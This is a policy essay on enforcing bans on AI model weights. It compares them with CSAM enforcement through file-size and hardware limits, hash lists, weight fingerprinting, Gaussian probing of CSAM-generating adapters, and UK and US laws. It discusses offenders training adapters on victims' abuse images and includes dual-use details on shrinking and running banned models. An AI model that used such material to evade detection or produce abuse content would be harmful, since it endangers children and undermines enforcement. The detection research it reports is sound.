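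Sanctions target the developer itself. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so American companies generally need a licence to supply it. This may have slowed Zhipu down, but it still released GLM-5.2 in June and, by September, the model whose hacking ability worried the House chairs. Sanctions would probably have more influence over a company such as Alibaba, which has customers and investors around the world, than over a laboratory that could survive on Chinese customers and state support.

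### What a state can do that a company cannot

China's government has far more control over these developers than Washington does. Every public AI service in China must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch, and developers had registered more than 700 models by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Beijing could use similar powers to stop companies from publishing weights. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed the release of a model as capable as Kimi K3.

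Beijing may yet decide to restrict the release of model weights. On 7 July Reuters reported that it was considering export controls on Chinese models, and FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) attributes this to growing concern about the models' hacking abilities. Moonshot nonetheless published Kimi K3's weights 20 days later. If China does restrict future releases, it may do so more out of fear of its own developers' models than because of American pressure.

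Unlike a company with offices in the United States, a state can also refuse to comply with a foreign ban. It can shelter developers who are under sanctions, pay them to continue, and keep a model for its own use. In July a Chinese military tender for a cyber training facility required suppliers to use DeepSeek. IANS also reports another military project that would put four Chinese companies' models on a network with no internet connection. If every public model library deleted those models, the military could keep its copies, and foreign regulators couldn't see them.

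The United States has also made exceptions for itself. Federal agencies were among the first to regain Mythos 5 in June, before the government lifted the order for everyone else. The agencies sensibly wanted it to defend their own computers, but China could give the same reason for keeping DeepSeek. Neither government is likely to give up a useful model while it suspects that the other has kept one. CSAM enforcement doesn't have this problem because, although police keep abuse images as evidence and to identify victims, no country falls behind its rivals by deleting them.

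Arrests would achieve little against a state. American prosecutors could charge a Chinese engineer, but they could try him only if he travelled to the United States or to a country willing to hand him over. Even then, his colleagues would still have the weights. China might also arrest an American engineer in return, which would make officials on both sides less willing to talk.

Governments would therefore have to negotiate, and they should begin with a goal they share. Washington restricted Fable because it feared what hackers could do with it, and Beijing reportedly has the same fear about Chinese models. The two could agree to test new models for hacking ability and to withhold the weights of any that exceed an agreed level. Each could check the most important part, that the weights are withheld from the public, without sending inspectors, because a developer can't publish weights in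 secret. A promise not to keep such models for military use would be much harder to verify, because a government could break it on a network closed to outsiders.

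## How much does the difference in file size matter?

Regulators have some reason to hope that a banned model would spread less freely than CSAM, because a leading model's files can take up millions of times more space than a photograph. Size matters mainly because most people would find a large model hard to host and run, though copying one is fairly easy. An army, however, can store and run a model of any size.

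### From parameters to hours

The size of a model's files is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. A byte is eight bits, so a trillion parameters take about 1,000 GB at 8 bits each and 500 GB at 4 bits. Using fewer bits means rounding each number more coarsely, which can make the model less accurate.

Real files come close to these figures. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, has a trillion parameters, and Willison (2025) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* that its files total 958.52 GB. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page, and uses 4-bit weights, so the formula gives 1,400 GB. Hyperstack, a company that rents out computing power, downloaded the 96 files and measured 1,561 GB. The measured size is larger partly because Moonshot keeps some weights at higher precision.

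Many open models are far smaller. In November 2026, the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Small, with 594 billion parameters, and Inkling 2 Mini, with 26 billion, according to *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini* (Faisal, 2026). Image generators can be smaller still. Alibaba's Qwen Image 2.1 has 7 billion parameters, according to *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* (Martindale, 2026). The table lists the measured size of Kimi K3 and estimates for the other models, based on an assumed 4 bits per parameter.

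| File | Parameters | Size | Download at 100 Mbit/s | Download at 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | None | 300 KB | 0.02 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| Qwen Image 2.1 | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 5 minutes | 28 seconds |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26 billion | 13 GB | 17 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 297 GB | 6.6 hours | 40 minutes |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,561 GB | 35 hours | 3.5 hours |

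At 8 bits per parameter, Inkling 2 Small would take up about 600 GB, two million times as much as the photograph. Downloading it would take about 13 hours on a 100 Mbit/s home connection and about 80 minutes at 1 Gbit/s.

### Why size does little to stop copying

The ratio of two million often overstates the difference in size between the two kinds of file, because much CSAM is video. Ten minutes of video at 8 Mbit/s takes up 600 MB, so a collection of a thousand such videos takes up as much storage as a 600 GB model.

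Some of the most harmful AI files are also tiny. An adapter with 50 million parameters at 16 bits takes up 100 MB, which a home connection can download in eight seconds. The user also needs the larger model that the adapter modifies, but that model is usually lawful and easy to find. Mai and colleagues cite a study that found that public model-hosting platforms carried 35,000 adapters capable of generating non-consensual images of individuals. At 100 MB each, they would take up 3.5 TB, little more than twice the size of Kimi K3.

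A 600 GB model fits on an ordinary one-terabyte portable drive. Someone could lend the drive to a friend, who could copy the model in 20 minutes at 500 MB a second. People can also shrink the files by rounding the parameters further. Tenten's *How to Run Kimi K2.5 Locally on Mac Studio M3 Ultra* describes a version of a trillion-parameter model that needs about 240 GB, or roughly 2 bits per parameter. Such severe rounding usually makes a model somewhat worse, but the model may still be good enough for the person who wants it.

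A 13-hour download might put off someone who is merely curious, but it wouldn't deter a company or a determined criminal, who could leave a computer running overnight.

### Serving a large file to many people

Size becomes a serious obstacle when someone wants to give a file to thousands of strangers. If 10,000 people download a 300 KB photograph from one server, the server sends 3 GB, which takes 24 seconds at 1 Gbit/s. If the same people download a 600 GB model, the server sends 6 million GB, which takes a year and a half at the same speed.

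Hosting a large model therefore takes a lot of storage and bandwidth, which somebody has to pay for. *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, a Hugging Face page from a project that shares compressed models, describes large models as "expensive to host" and storage as the main bottleneck. The project uses the page to ask for donations, so it has reason to stress the cost, but the arithmetic supports the claim. An amateur with a cheap web server can't replace a library such as Hugging Face for models of this size.

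File size matters less on file-sharing networks, because each person who downloads a piece of the file can pass it on to others. Together they supply bandwidth that no single member could. Mai and colleagues note that signs of how people use a model, such as download counts, also disappear when it moves to file-sharing sites or private forums. But a file-sharing network works well only while enough people keep the whole file online, and they have to share every new version from scratch.

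Foreign libraries are a bigger gap in enforcement. Moonshot's page for Kimi K3 links to both Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese library, so an American order to remove the model would leave the ModelScope copy online.

### What it takes to run one

A model has to be run before it is of any use, whereas a photograph can be viewed as soon as it arrives. Running the largest models is much harder than downloading them.

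A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the computer reads the weights it needs from memory. Kimi K3 divides most of its parameters among 896 groups, called experts, and uses 16 of them for each token. Only about 104 billion parameters are active for any given token, but the choice of experts changes from token to token, so the computer needs quick access to all 2.8 trillion.

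Suppose someone ran the model on a desktop computer, leaving the weights on a drive that reads 5 GB a second. The active parameters take up about 52 GB at 4 bits, so each token would take about ten seconds. An answer of 20,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning, would take more than two days. That is far too slow for a customer-service assistant, but someone with a single dangerous question might be willing to wait.

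To run at a useful speed, a model must fit entirely in the chips' fast memory. Kimi K3 "can barely fit" in a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of a popular program for running models. With the B200, which has less memory, it needs at least 16 chips. On 16 Nvidia GB300 chips, the developers reached 118 tokens a second for a single user. They raised this to 370 by adding a small model that predicts several tokens ahead for Kimi K3 to check. At that speed, the 20,000-token answer would take less than a minute.

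Hyperstack also got Kimi K3 running on 32 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, which together rent for $64 an hour. Running them continuously for a year would cost about $560,000. Hyperstack notes in a separate guide that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving many customers efficiently.

Enthusiasts have found cheaper ways to run the model. MindStudio, a software company, describes a test of Kimi K3 on four linked Mac Studios, Apple's powerful desktop computers, which cost about $64,000 in total. The cluster ran the whole model at 14.7 tokens a second and took about four hours to build a web application, whereas a cloud service using other models took 15 minutes. A small firm or a well-funded criminal group could buy such a cluster, but hardly anyone has one at home.

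Cost is a weaker barrier than these prices suggest, because people can rent the chips. Four hours on Hyperstack's 32 chips would cost $256, which many criminals could afford. Having to use somebody else's computers is a better protection, because the cloud company knows who is paying and can cut the customer off. It could also ask anyone who rents 32 such chips what the chips are for, without looking through the files of customers who rent only one.

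Many users of open models never handle the weights, because they send their questions to a company that runs the model for them. One such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. If the law required Fireworks to drop a model, all of its customers would lose access at once, as Anthropic's customers lost Fable in June.

American orders have less effect on data centres in China. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), Huawei has announced that its own systems can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer model of the same size whose weights Moonshot released in November. An American could use the model there over the internet, so the physical difficulty of running it helps Washington only where it can influence data centres. This is one reason governments also try to control chips.

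### Small models are catching up

This protection depends on capable models being large, and the size needed for a given level of ability has been falling quickly. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers may tune small models for particular tests, so the real lag behind the best models could be somewhat longer.

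Results from 2026 also suggest that smaller models can do work that once needed larger ones. The blog Neoteric (2026) reported in May that Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B had beaten Qwen3.5-397B, a previous-generation model almost 15 times its size, on coding. A month later, Migdał (2026), in *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, called the Qwen 3.6 models the first he could run locally that made sense as a general intelligence. The 27-billion-parameter version made his MacBook uncomfortably hot, but it handled writing tasks that a year earlier had needed GPT-4.5, then one of OpenAI's most expensive models.

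In November, Inkling 2 Mini brought a further gain in speed. It runs on a Mac with 32 GB of memory, and on two older gaming cards it writes about 200 tokens a second, according to Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026). That is more than 13 times as fast as Kimi K3 on the Mac cluster. It also beat Qwen3.8-27B on most published coding tests. But in the first independent test of real coding work it ranked below Qwen, because it read the code but didn't edit any files. Epoch AI had warned about this kind of weakness.

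The largest open models still perform better than smaller ones. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's benchmark index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. No open-weight model had come so close to the best closed ones. How much its size helps varies by task. On software tasks that Amazon (2026) drew from its own work and kept out of its training data, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 58.6, while Inkling 2 Small, with about a fifth as many parameters, scored 51.3. The gap was much wider on a public test of automating office work, where they scored 73.3 and 45.6.

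Better software also makes existing hardware more useful. *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* (Weinbach, December 2025) describes how an Apple update let linked Macs exchange data with far less delay, raising Kimi K2's speed from 5 tokens a second to 25 without any new machines. Hardware prices are less predictable, and MindStudio reports that the Mac configuration it tested is apparently no longer for sale.

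Osman (2026) forecasts in *The Desktop Frontier* that in roughly 18 months a single gaming card with 32 GB of memory will run a model as capable as Zhipu's GLM-5.2. This is one engineer's prediction, and small models may keep failing at long or unusual tasks. But the predicted progress would only continue the pace that Epoch AI measured, so a government planning a ban should take the forecast seriously.

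How much file size affects a ban depends on what the government wants to prevent. If it wants to keep the most capable models from circulating widely, their size will continue to make the ban easier to enforce, because they will probably still need a data centre. If it wants to deny people a particular ability, such as designing a dangerous virus, the ban will become harder to enforce each year as the ability appears in smaller models. Delaying access to that ability can still be valuable. With two years' warning, a bank can fix many of the flaws that a hacker's model would find, although protecting a whole population against a new virus may take longer.

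Withholding the largest models might lengthen the delay. Neoteric attributes the recent progress of small models partly to distillation from larger ones, so developers would have fewer good models to distill from if the best weights stayed private. They could still train on the outputs of closed models, as American agencies accuse six Chinese developers of doing.

### Where enforcement would have to reach

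A government could enforce a ban on a model as large as Kimi K3 fairly lightly, by ordering model libraries to stop offering the weights and data centres to stop running them. Some people would keep copies on portable drives, but police would not need to search homes for them, because the copies would be of little use without costly hardware. Owners of Mac clusters and customers of foreign data centres would escape the ban, which is acceptable unless a single user could cause a catastrophe.

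The same orders would achieve much less against a 13 GB model. Removing it from libraries would make it harder for new users to find, as takedown does for CSAM, but every existing copy would keep running at full speed on a laptop with no internet connection. To reach those copies, the state would have to scan people's devices or search their homes. Only extreme harm would justify that, since most copies would belong to people doing ordinary work.

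Image generators can already run on consumer hardware. Qwen Image 2.1 can make a picture in less than 30 seconds on an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020. A criminal who adapts a generator of that size doesn't need a data centre that the authorities could regulate. The police would therefore have to look for models built to produce CSAM where they already look for the images, on offenders' own devices.

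## Can a list of known files do for weights what it does for images?

When police search a suspect's laptop for abuse images, software can compare the files with a hash list and pick out those already identified as CSAM, so officers don't have to open every picture. Anyone enforcing a ban on model weights would want a similar list, but it would work as well only if the same files kept turning up, software could recognise them after ordinary changes, and somebody could confirm that each one belonged on the list.

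### Why lists work for images

People share the same abuse images for years. In 2025 companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images, 48% of them unique, and 26.3 million videos, 28% of them unique. Without software to recognise copies, analysts would have to watch each unique video more than three times on average.

Some unique files are old. A photograph that police seized in 2005 counts as unique if companies reported it only once in 2025, even though NCMEC's software would recognise it. If analysts had labelled every new file the moment it arrived, a list would therefore have missed at most 48% of the images and 28% of the videos. In practice, labelling takes time, and the list also misses every copy that arrives before an analyst has labelled the file. The share of new material is probably higher in circulation than in the reports, because companies find many of the files they report by checking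 them against hash lists.

With perceptual hashing, a list entry can still match a picture after someone resizes it or saves it in another format. Video was harder because companies' hashing systems did not work together. The Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* describes a project that the industry group began in 2022 with NCMEC, Meta and Google to fix this. The project has helped companies hash and detect more than 750,000 videos.

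Trained staff also confirm each entry, at least three times in NCMEC's case. Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou tested how much the extra reviews matter in *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?* (2026). Three Dutch police experts judged 2,031 images and videos, and adding the third expert revealed disagreement in 8% of cases. The experts found it hard to estimate ages, and when a picture showed no explicit abuse, they sometimes judged it by the known series it came from. They agreed more often when they could see each other's votes, either because this helped them catch mistakes or because they deferred to colleagues.

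Organisations keep disputed files off their lists until reviewers agree, so a list can be far more accurate than any one reviewer. Concentrix (2024), an outsourcing company, audited NCMEC's list. According to NCMEC, Concentrix's moderators confirmed 99.99% of 538,922 unique files as CSAM, leaving roughly 50 unconfirmed. A single wrong entry would lead every company using the list to flag an innocent picture.

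### A 15-second scan at the border

Britain uses a list to check travellers' phones and laptops. The Home Office's Child Abuse Image Database holds millions of files from police investigations, and software can check a device against it in about 15 seconds. The software alerts the officer to a match without displaying the picture. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a Border Force officer who reasonably suspects that a device contains CSAM can require its owner to unlock it. Refusing without reasonable cause is an offence, and officers can then seize the device and copy everything on it.

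In trials, officers asked travellers for consent, and about a fifth refused. Of the 44 devices officers examined, about 31 (70%) yielded intelligence that police could act on, and a third of that intelligence was relevant to protecting children. This is a high yield for such a quick check, but the government doesn't explain in its factsheet how officers chose the travellers, and intelligence may not lead to a conviction. The scan also misses any picture that isn't in the database, such as one that an abuser has taken and never shared.

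A scan for a small AI model could be almost as fast. At 500 MB a second, a computer needs 26 seconds to read and hash a 13 GB file. But the hash would match only an exact copy, and many people who use open models alter them.

### Ordinary use changes the file

Fine-tuning a model, rounding its weights or merging it with another model is lawful, but each gives the file a new cryptographic hash.

Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, found that 21% of 5.7 million model files on Hugging Face were exact duplicates, often because users had uploaded a popular model again without changing it. A list of exact files would catch those copies, but at least 99.6% of the language models were fine-tuned versions of others. The 21% isn't directly comparable with NCMEC's figures, because Hugging Face may hold one copy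 of a file that a million people have downloaded, while NCMEC receives another copy of a file each time a company reports it.

If the United States banned Alibaba's Qwen models and listed the hashes of the files Alibaba had published, the list would catch unaltered copies but miss most derivatives. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that it had released more than 460 open models, from which other people had made over 300,000 derivatives. In a report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives on its own site, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day.

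Adding 200 hashes a day would be easy, since NCMEC labelled an average of 40,000 files a day in 2025, but it would be hard to know which files to add. An analyst can see what a photograph shows, whereas nobody can tell where a model came from by looking at its billions of weights, and more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no record of their parent model. Other derivatives, such as Airbnb's customised versions of Qwen, are never uploaded to a public library.

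### Recognising a model's relatives

Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so the fine-tuned model still resembles the original. Researchers use this resemblance to compute fingerprints, which are the closest equivalent to a perceptual hash for weights.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that samples the same positions in every model's files and measures how closely the numbers agree. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 MB of the 15 GB total and takes about two minutes. A compressed copy of one Mistral model scored 0.998 for similarity with its parent and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. In the main test, the tool named the right parent for all 13 derivatives and made no false matches in 107 wrong pairings. That test was too small to rule out an error rate of 1%, which is equivalent to 29,000 of the 2.9 million repositories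 on Hugging Face.

Other methods have also done well in tests. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, identify a model's parent from its responses to specially chosen prompts. They found almost no false matches when they tested this on about 700 altered versions of five models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that heavy fine-tuning weakened some weight-based fingerprints, while its own method still gave near-perfect similarity.

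Mai and colleagues are more cautious about the field as a whole. They call fingerprinting methods "nascent", note that nobody has studied their reliability at scale, and report that some earlier ones are easy to circumvent. Wang and colleagues used a simpler measure, the number of bits that differ between two models, to classify pairs as related or unrelated with 93.5% accuracy. That is good enough for saving storage space, where a mistake does little harm, but far too low to justify accusing anyone.

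A 2025 dispute shows what a contested match might look like. An anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from one of Alibaba's. Certain patterns in the two models' weights had a correlation of 0.927, whereas unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied it, and the argument continued in the international press. No neutral party could rerun the numbers, whereas an investigator can check a disputed match between two photographs by putting them side by side.

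Even a perfect fingerprint would show only whether a model's weights derive from those of a listed model. A distilled model inherits none of the original's weights, so comparing weights can't connect the two. A model trained from scratch also matches nothing on the list, even if it can do everything a banned model can, which leaves a serious gap in a ban based on capability. A new abuse photograph matches nothing either, but an analyst who sees it can usually tell what it is and add it to the list.

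### Recognising what a model is for

Researchers would like to recognise when a model was built to produce CSAM. The obvious test is to run the model and see what it makes, but that is illegal for almost everyone. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026), by a team from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, introduces a method called Gaussian probing that produces no images. The work concentrates on adapters.

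Image generators of the kind they studied start with random noise and remove it in steps until a picture emerges. The researchers attach an adapter to the generator, feed in noise without any text request, and record the activity in some of the generator's internal layers over 30 steps. They never convert the result into a picture. In the simplest version, the adapter's signature is the average of these recordings:

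Φ = (1/mT) Σⱼ Σₜ Hₜ(νⱼ)

Here m is the number of noise samples, T is the number of steps, and Hₜ(νⱼ) is the internal activity at step t for noise sample νⱼ. A simple classifier then learns from labelled examples whether a signature belongs to an ordinary adapter, one for adult pornography or one for CSAM.

The team compared probing with a classifier that examined the weights directly. On adapters from Civitai, the two were about equally good at telling pornographic adapters from ordinary ones. Probing scored 0.924 and the weight-based classifier scored 0.920, where the score is the chance of ranking a random pornographic adapter above a random ordinary one and guessing would score 0.5. The researchers then altered the adapters without changing their behavior. The weight-based score fell to 0.832, while the probing score rose slightly to 0.943. The weight-based classifier had been relying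 partly on incidental traces of how people trained their adapters.

The main test used about 1,000 adapters from Civitai and 126 built to produce CSAM, and the method identified all 126. Authorised organisations kept the CSAM adapters, and the researchers never possessed them or any CSAM.

| Image generator | Noise samples | CSAM adapters | Missed | Highest miss rate the result allows | Ordinary adapters wrongly flagged |
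|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 512 | 18 | 0 | 15% | Under 1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 512 | 34 | 0 | 8% | Under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 4 | 74 | 0 | 4% | 4.21% |

The fifth column is calculated from the sample sizes at 95% confidence, assuming that the adapters were typical of those in circulation. The classifier also flagged about 2% to 4% of the pornographic adapters, including 1.90% of those for FLUX.1-dev. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that some of these flags were correct, because the adapters' makers may have trained them on CSAM.

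These are excellent results for so few examples, but even a small error rate produces many false alarms on a busy site. Civitai has reported hundreds of thousands of new adapters in a single month. Suppose there were 200,000, and 200 of them were for making CSAM. If the method caught all 200 and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, moderators would have about 2,200 adapters to check, of which 9% would be for making CSAM. If it wrongly flagged 4.21%, the rate for FLUX.1-dev, they would have about 8,600 to check, and the share would fall to 2%.

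Somebody would then have to settle the doubtful cases, and this is the main reason a list of weights would be less reliable than a list of images. Three analysts can look at a photograph, but in the United States, as Kale and colleagues explain, even reporting hotlines are not allowed to test whether a model can generate CSAM. Police are allowed to, but they might lack the money or technical skill. Moderators could settle the obvious cases by reading an adapter's description and looking at its sample pictures.

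The study also didn't test complete models or components that become harmful only in combination, just adapters trained directly on harmful material. The researchers tried one kind of deliberate alteration and ask anyone who finds another weakness to report it privately. They think similar methods could help with models that assist in hacking or making bioweapons. But testers can usually run those models and examine their answers lawfully, so a regulator enforcing a capability ban would do better to rely on such tests.

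### Where weights have the advantage

Weights are easier to track than images in one respect, because few organisations make the originals. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts about 1,500 mainline open language models as the foundation of the ecosystem. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found that fine-tuning had become concentrated on models from five organisations, including Alibaba, Meta and Google. A regulator could fingerprint 1,500 models individually, whereas NCMEC's shared list contains more than 12 million hashes.

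Developers also announce their major releases. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, any government could have downloaded the official files and computed their fingerprints within days. Police, by contrast, may not see an abuse photograph until it has circulated in a closed group for years.

Searching the main library is feasible too. Checking its 2.9 million repositories at two minutes each would take one computer 11 years, but a hundred computers could finish in about six weeks. This is a rough estimate, because larger models would take longer and Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can't yet read every file format.

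These advantages mostly help with an origin ban, where the authorities know whose models they are looking for. They help much less with adapters for making CSAM, which individuals can train at home and share without announcing them. Those adapters spread much as the images do, and are harder for software to recognise.

### What a match could justify

Exact matching is reliable enough for a model library to remove files automatically. Hugging Face already computes a hash of each file to avoid storing duplicates, so blocking a few thousand listed hashes would take very little extra work. If a regulator listed a file by mistake, the library could restore it the same day.

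A fingerprint match or an alarm from Gaussian probing justifies a milder response. A library could reasonably hold back the upload, ask the uploader where the model came from and have a moderator look at the page. Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst possible failure of their tool, so they designed it to report only that a model's weights are "statistically consistent" with a particular parent.

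None of these methods should be enough to convict anyone. If a model has many lawful users, even a perfect match is weak evidence of a crime. A match with a derivative is weaker still, because its owner may not know which model it was derived from. Cursor's customers, for example, didn't know where Composer 2 came from. A court can check a CSAM match by having somebody look at the picture, but to check a match between weights it would have to hear experts argue over a correlation. Prosecutors should therefore also need evidence of what the defendant knew and did, such as messages or the images used for training.

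## What happens when the forbidden file is a model built to make CSAM?

Most of the differences between CSAM and AI models disappear when somebody builds a model to produce CSAM. Hardly anyone defends such a model, members of the public have no lawful use for it, and the people who want it have strong reasons to hide. It is often an adapter small enough to send between phones. If lawmakers can treat any model like an abuse photograph, they should be able to treat this kind that way. But the file still contains weights, so a police officer who opens it sees only numbers.

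### The scale of the problem

In 2025 Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse, according to its *Harm without limits* (2026). The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated videos, up from 13 the year before. AI material is still a small share of what the IWF handles, but it tends to be more severe. Analysts put 65% of the AI videos in the most extreme category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

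American figures look much larger. CyberTipline reports linked to generative AI rose from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. But 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's AI division, which was checking data for training its models, and most of them were mistaken.

Of the remaining reports, more than 145,000 concerned users who uploaded a CSAM file to an AI tool without typing instructions, and more than 30,000 concerned users who uploaded a file with a typed request. Just over 7,000 concerned people who had generated or possessed AI-made CSAM. Another 133,000 contained no explanation of how AI was involved. Companies also seem to report much AI-generated material without recognizing it as such. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 files as AI-generated, while companies had marked only about 11,000.

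Most of these reports describe what people did on companies' own services. Someone who runs a model at home appears in the figures only if they share a picture where a company can find it.

Nobody knows how many models people have built for this purpose. In December 2025 IWF analysts found 202 on one dark-web forum, including some that reproduced the likenesses of child actors and known abuse victims. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* mentions a web page with links to models of 128 named victims.

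One victim is a woman in her twenties whom the IWF calls Olivia. Someone she trusted abused her between the ages of three and eight, and the pictures have circulated ever since. Offenders have now used them to train adapters, which they have offered for free. Unlike copies of the old photographs, these adapters let strangers make pictures of abuse that never took place. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) lists training on abuse images and editing photographs of real children among the ways synthetic material can still victimise a child.

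The harm is harder to demonstrate when a model's images depict no real child and nobody trained it on abuse images. The IWF argues that even this material strengthens sexual interest in children and makes contact offences more likely. It cites a 2021 survey of 5,171 people, in which 37% said they had sought contact with a child after viewing CSAM. But the survey relied on self-reports, and it can't show that viewing the material caused them to seek contact. The case for a ban is therefore strongest for models like those trained on Olivia's pictures.

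### What the British offence covers

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating CSAM, or in helping to create it. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years, and anyone sentenced to at least 12 months must register as a sex offender.

A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so weights clearly qualify. That wording avoids the argument over whether weights are data "capable of conversion" into an image. Prosecutors don't have to recover a picture from the model or show that anyone trained it on CSAM. The offence would therefore cover a model distilled entirely from synthetic pictures, closing the gap that Gupta foresaw in 2024.

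Mai and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, describe the offence as depending on intent rather than capability. The relevant intent seems to be that of whoever made or adapted the model. Someone who downloads an adapter that another person built for making CSAM, and never runs it, would still commit the offence by keeping it, much as he would by keeping an abuse photograph.

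He would have a defence if he could prove that he neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the adapter was. He would also have one if somebody had sent it to him unasked and he hadn't kept it for an unreasonable time. Defendants don't usually have to prove their own ignorance, and requiring this would be harsh on users of a general-purpose model, who often don't know which other models it derives from. But few people acquire a CSAM generator innocently. Other defences cover people preventing or investigating crime, the intelligence agencies, and Ofcom, the communications regulator.

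A hosting company doesn't commit the offence if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and removes the model promptly once it does know. Like an American platform under the reporting law, it has to act on what it knows but doesn't have to search for illegal material. This protects honest hosts but gives careless ones little reason to check what users upload. Company directors commit the offence themselves if they consent to or connive in their company's crime, and British citizens and companies can be liable for what they do abroad.

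Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own versions. The Scottish version in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers only generators of photographs and images that look like photographs. The other two also cover generators of illegal drawings and cartoons.

The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but ministers choose when most of its provisions begin. In late August, the official text still marked all three versions as prospective, meaning not yet in force. The law firm DWF's guide, *Crime and Policing Act 2026 seven key policing changes now in force*, lists "image generators" among the provisions that began on 29 June. This probably refers to the Act's separate offence covering generators of intimate images of adults.

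### Four American approaches

US federal prosecutors can charge someone over some AI-generated pictures, or for keeping the abuse images used to train a model. But no federal offence is designed for cases where police find only the model. Some states have passed their own laws, which Mai and colleagues compare with the British law.

| Law | Conduct covered | What makes the tool illegal | Is possession enough? |
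|---|---|---|---|
| UK, section 72 | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering | Somebody made or adapted it for creating CSAM | Yes |
| Tennessee | Producing, possessing or distributing | Somebody designed it for creating CSAM | Yes |
| Texas | Developing or distributing | The sole intent is to produce CSAM | No |
| Minnesota | Providing or advertising a service | It "nudifies" pictures of identifiable people | No |
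| US federal law | Offences concern images, not tools | Not applicable | No |

Tennessee's law is the closest to Britain's. The Texas law is narrower, because a developer could argue that a model also had another purpose, such as producing lawful pornography of adults. The Texas law also doesn't cover people who only possess the model.

Minnesota's law regulates what a service does. It forbids the owner of a website or program to let users "nudify" an identifiable adult or child, which means using AI to make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked. The law exempts services that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user. This exemption protects ordinary editing software, but probably also many of the adapters that offenders exchange, because users have to know how to run them.

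The United States has no federal offence covering these models, so American prosecutors have more reason than British ones to argue that the weights are themselves illegal images. Mai and colleagues cite one study that partly reconstructed a person's training pictures from an adapter's weights alone. That supports the argument, but partly reconstructing pictures in a laboratory is very different from extracting them from a zip file, and courts are unlikely to treat the two as equivalent without better evidence.

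The European Union may follow Britain. According to the IWF, a proposed directive would outlaw creating, fine-tuning, possessing, distributing or offering models designed to produce CSAM. EU institutions were still negotiating the directive in March 2026.

### Proving what a model is for

Suppose police find an image generator on a suspect's laptop but no prompts or pictures. They suspect somebody adapted it to make CSAM. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions in Britain or the United States that show how much evidence a court would require.

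The easiest evidence to understand would come from outside the weights, such as the forum where the suspect got the model, an advertisement for it, or a folder name that reveals the model's purpose. Some adapters also contain the captions or filenames of their training pictures, but this information is often missing.

If there is nothing of this kind, showing that the model can produce CSAM isn't enough, because general-purpose models can produce explicit images too. Mai and colleagues suggest measuring a model's propensity, meaning how readily it produces abuse images compared with other pictures, and its uplift, meaning how much it adds to what its user could already do. An adapter that makes abuse images far easier to produce than the original generator did is hard to explain innocently. But researchers would normally measure either by running the model, which is a crime for almost everyone.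 Methods that avoid producing pictures may help, but nobody has settled how specialised a model must be before a court should infer what its maker intended.

Police could also try to show that somebody trained the model on CSAM. Researchers have tests, called membership inference attacks, for whether a particular picture was in a model's training data. They work better on small adapters trained on few pictures, as CSAM adapters often are. However, investigators need to know which picture to look for, and existing tests don't consistently keep false matches low enough for a court. If British police tested a million images from their database against one adapter, a test that wrongly matched one in every thousand would produce about 1,000 false matches. The test would be much more useful if police already suspected that the adapter depicted a particular victim and could test only pictures of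 that child.

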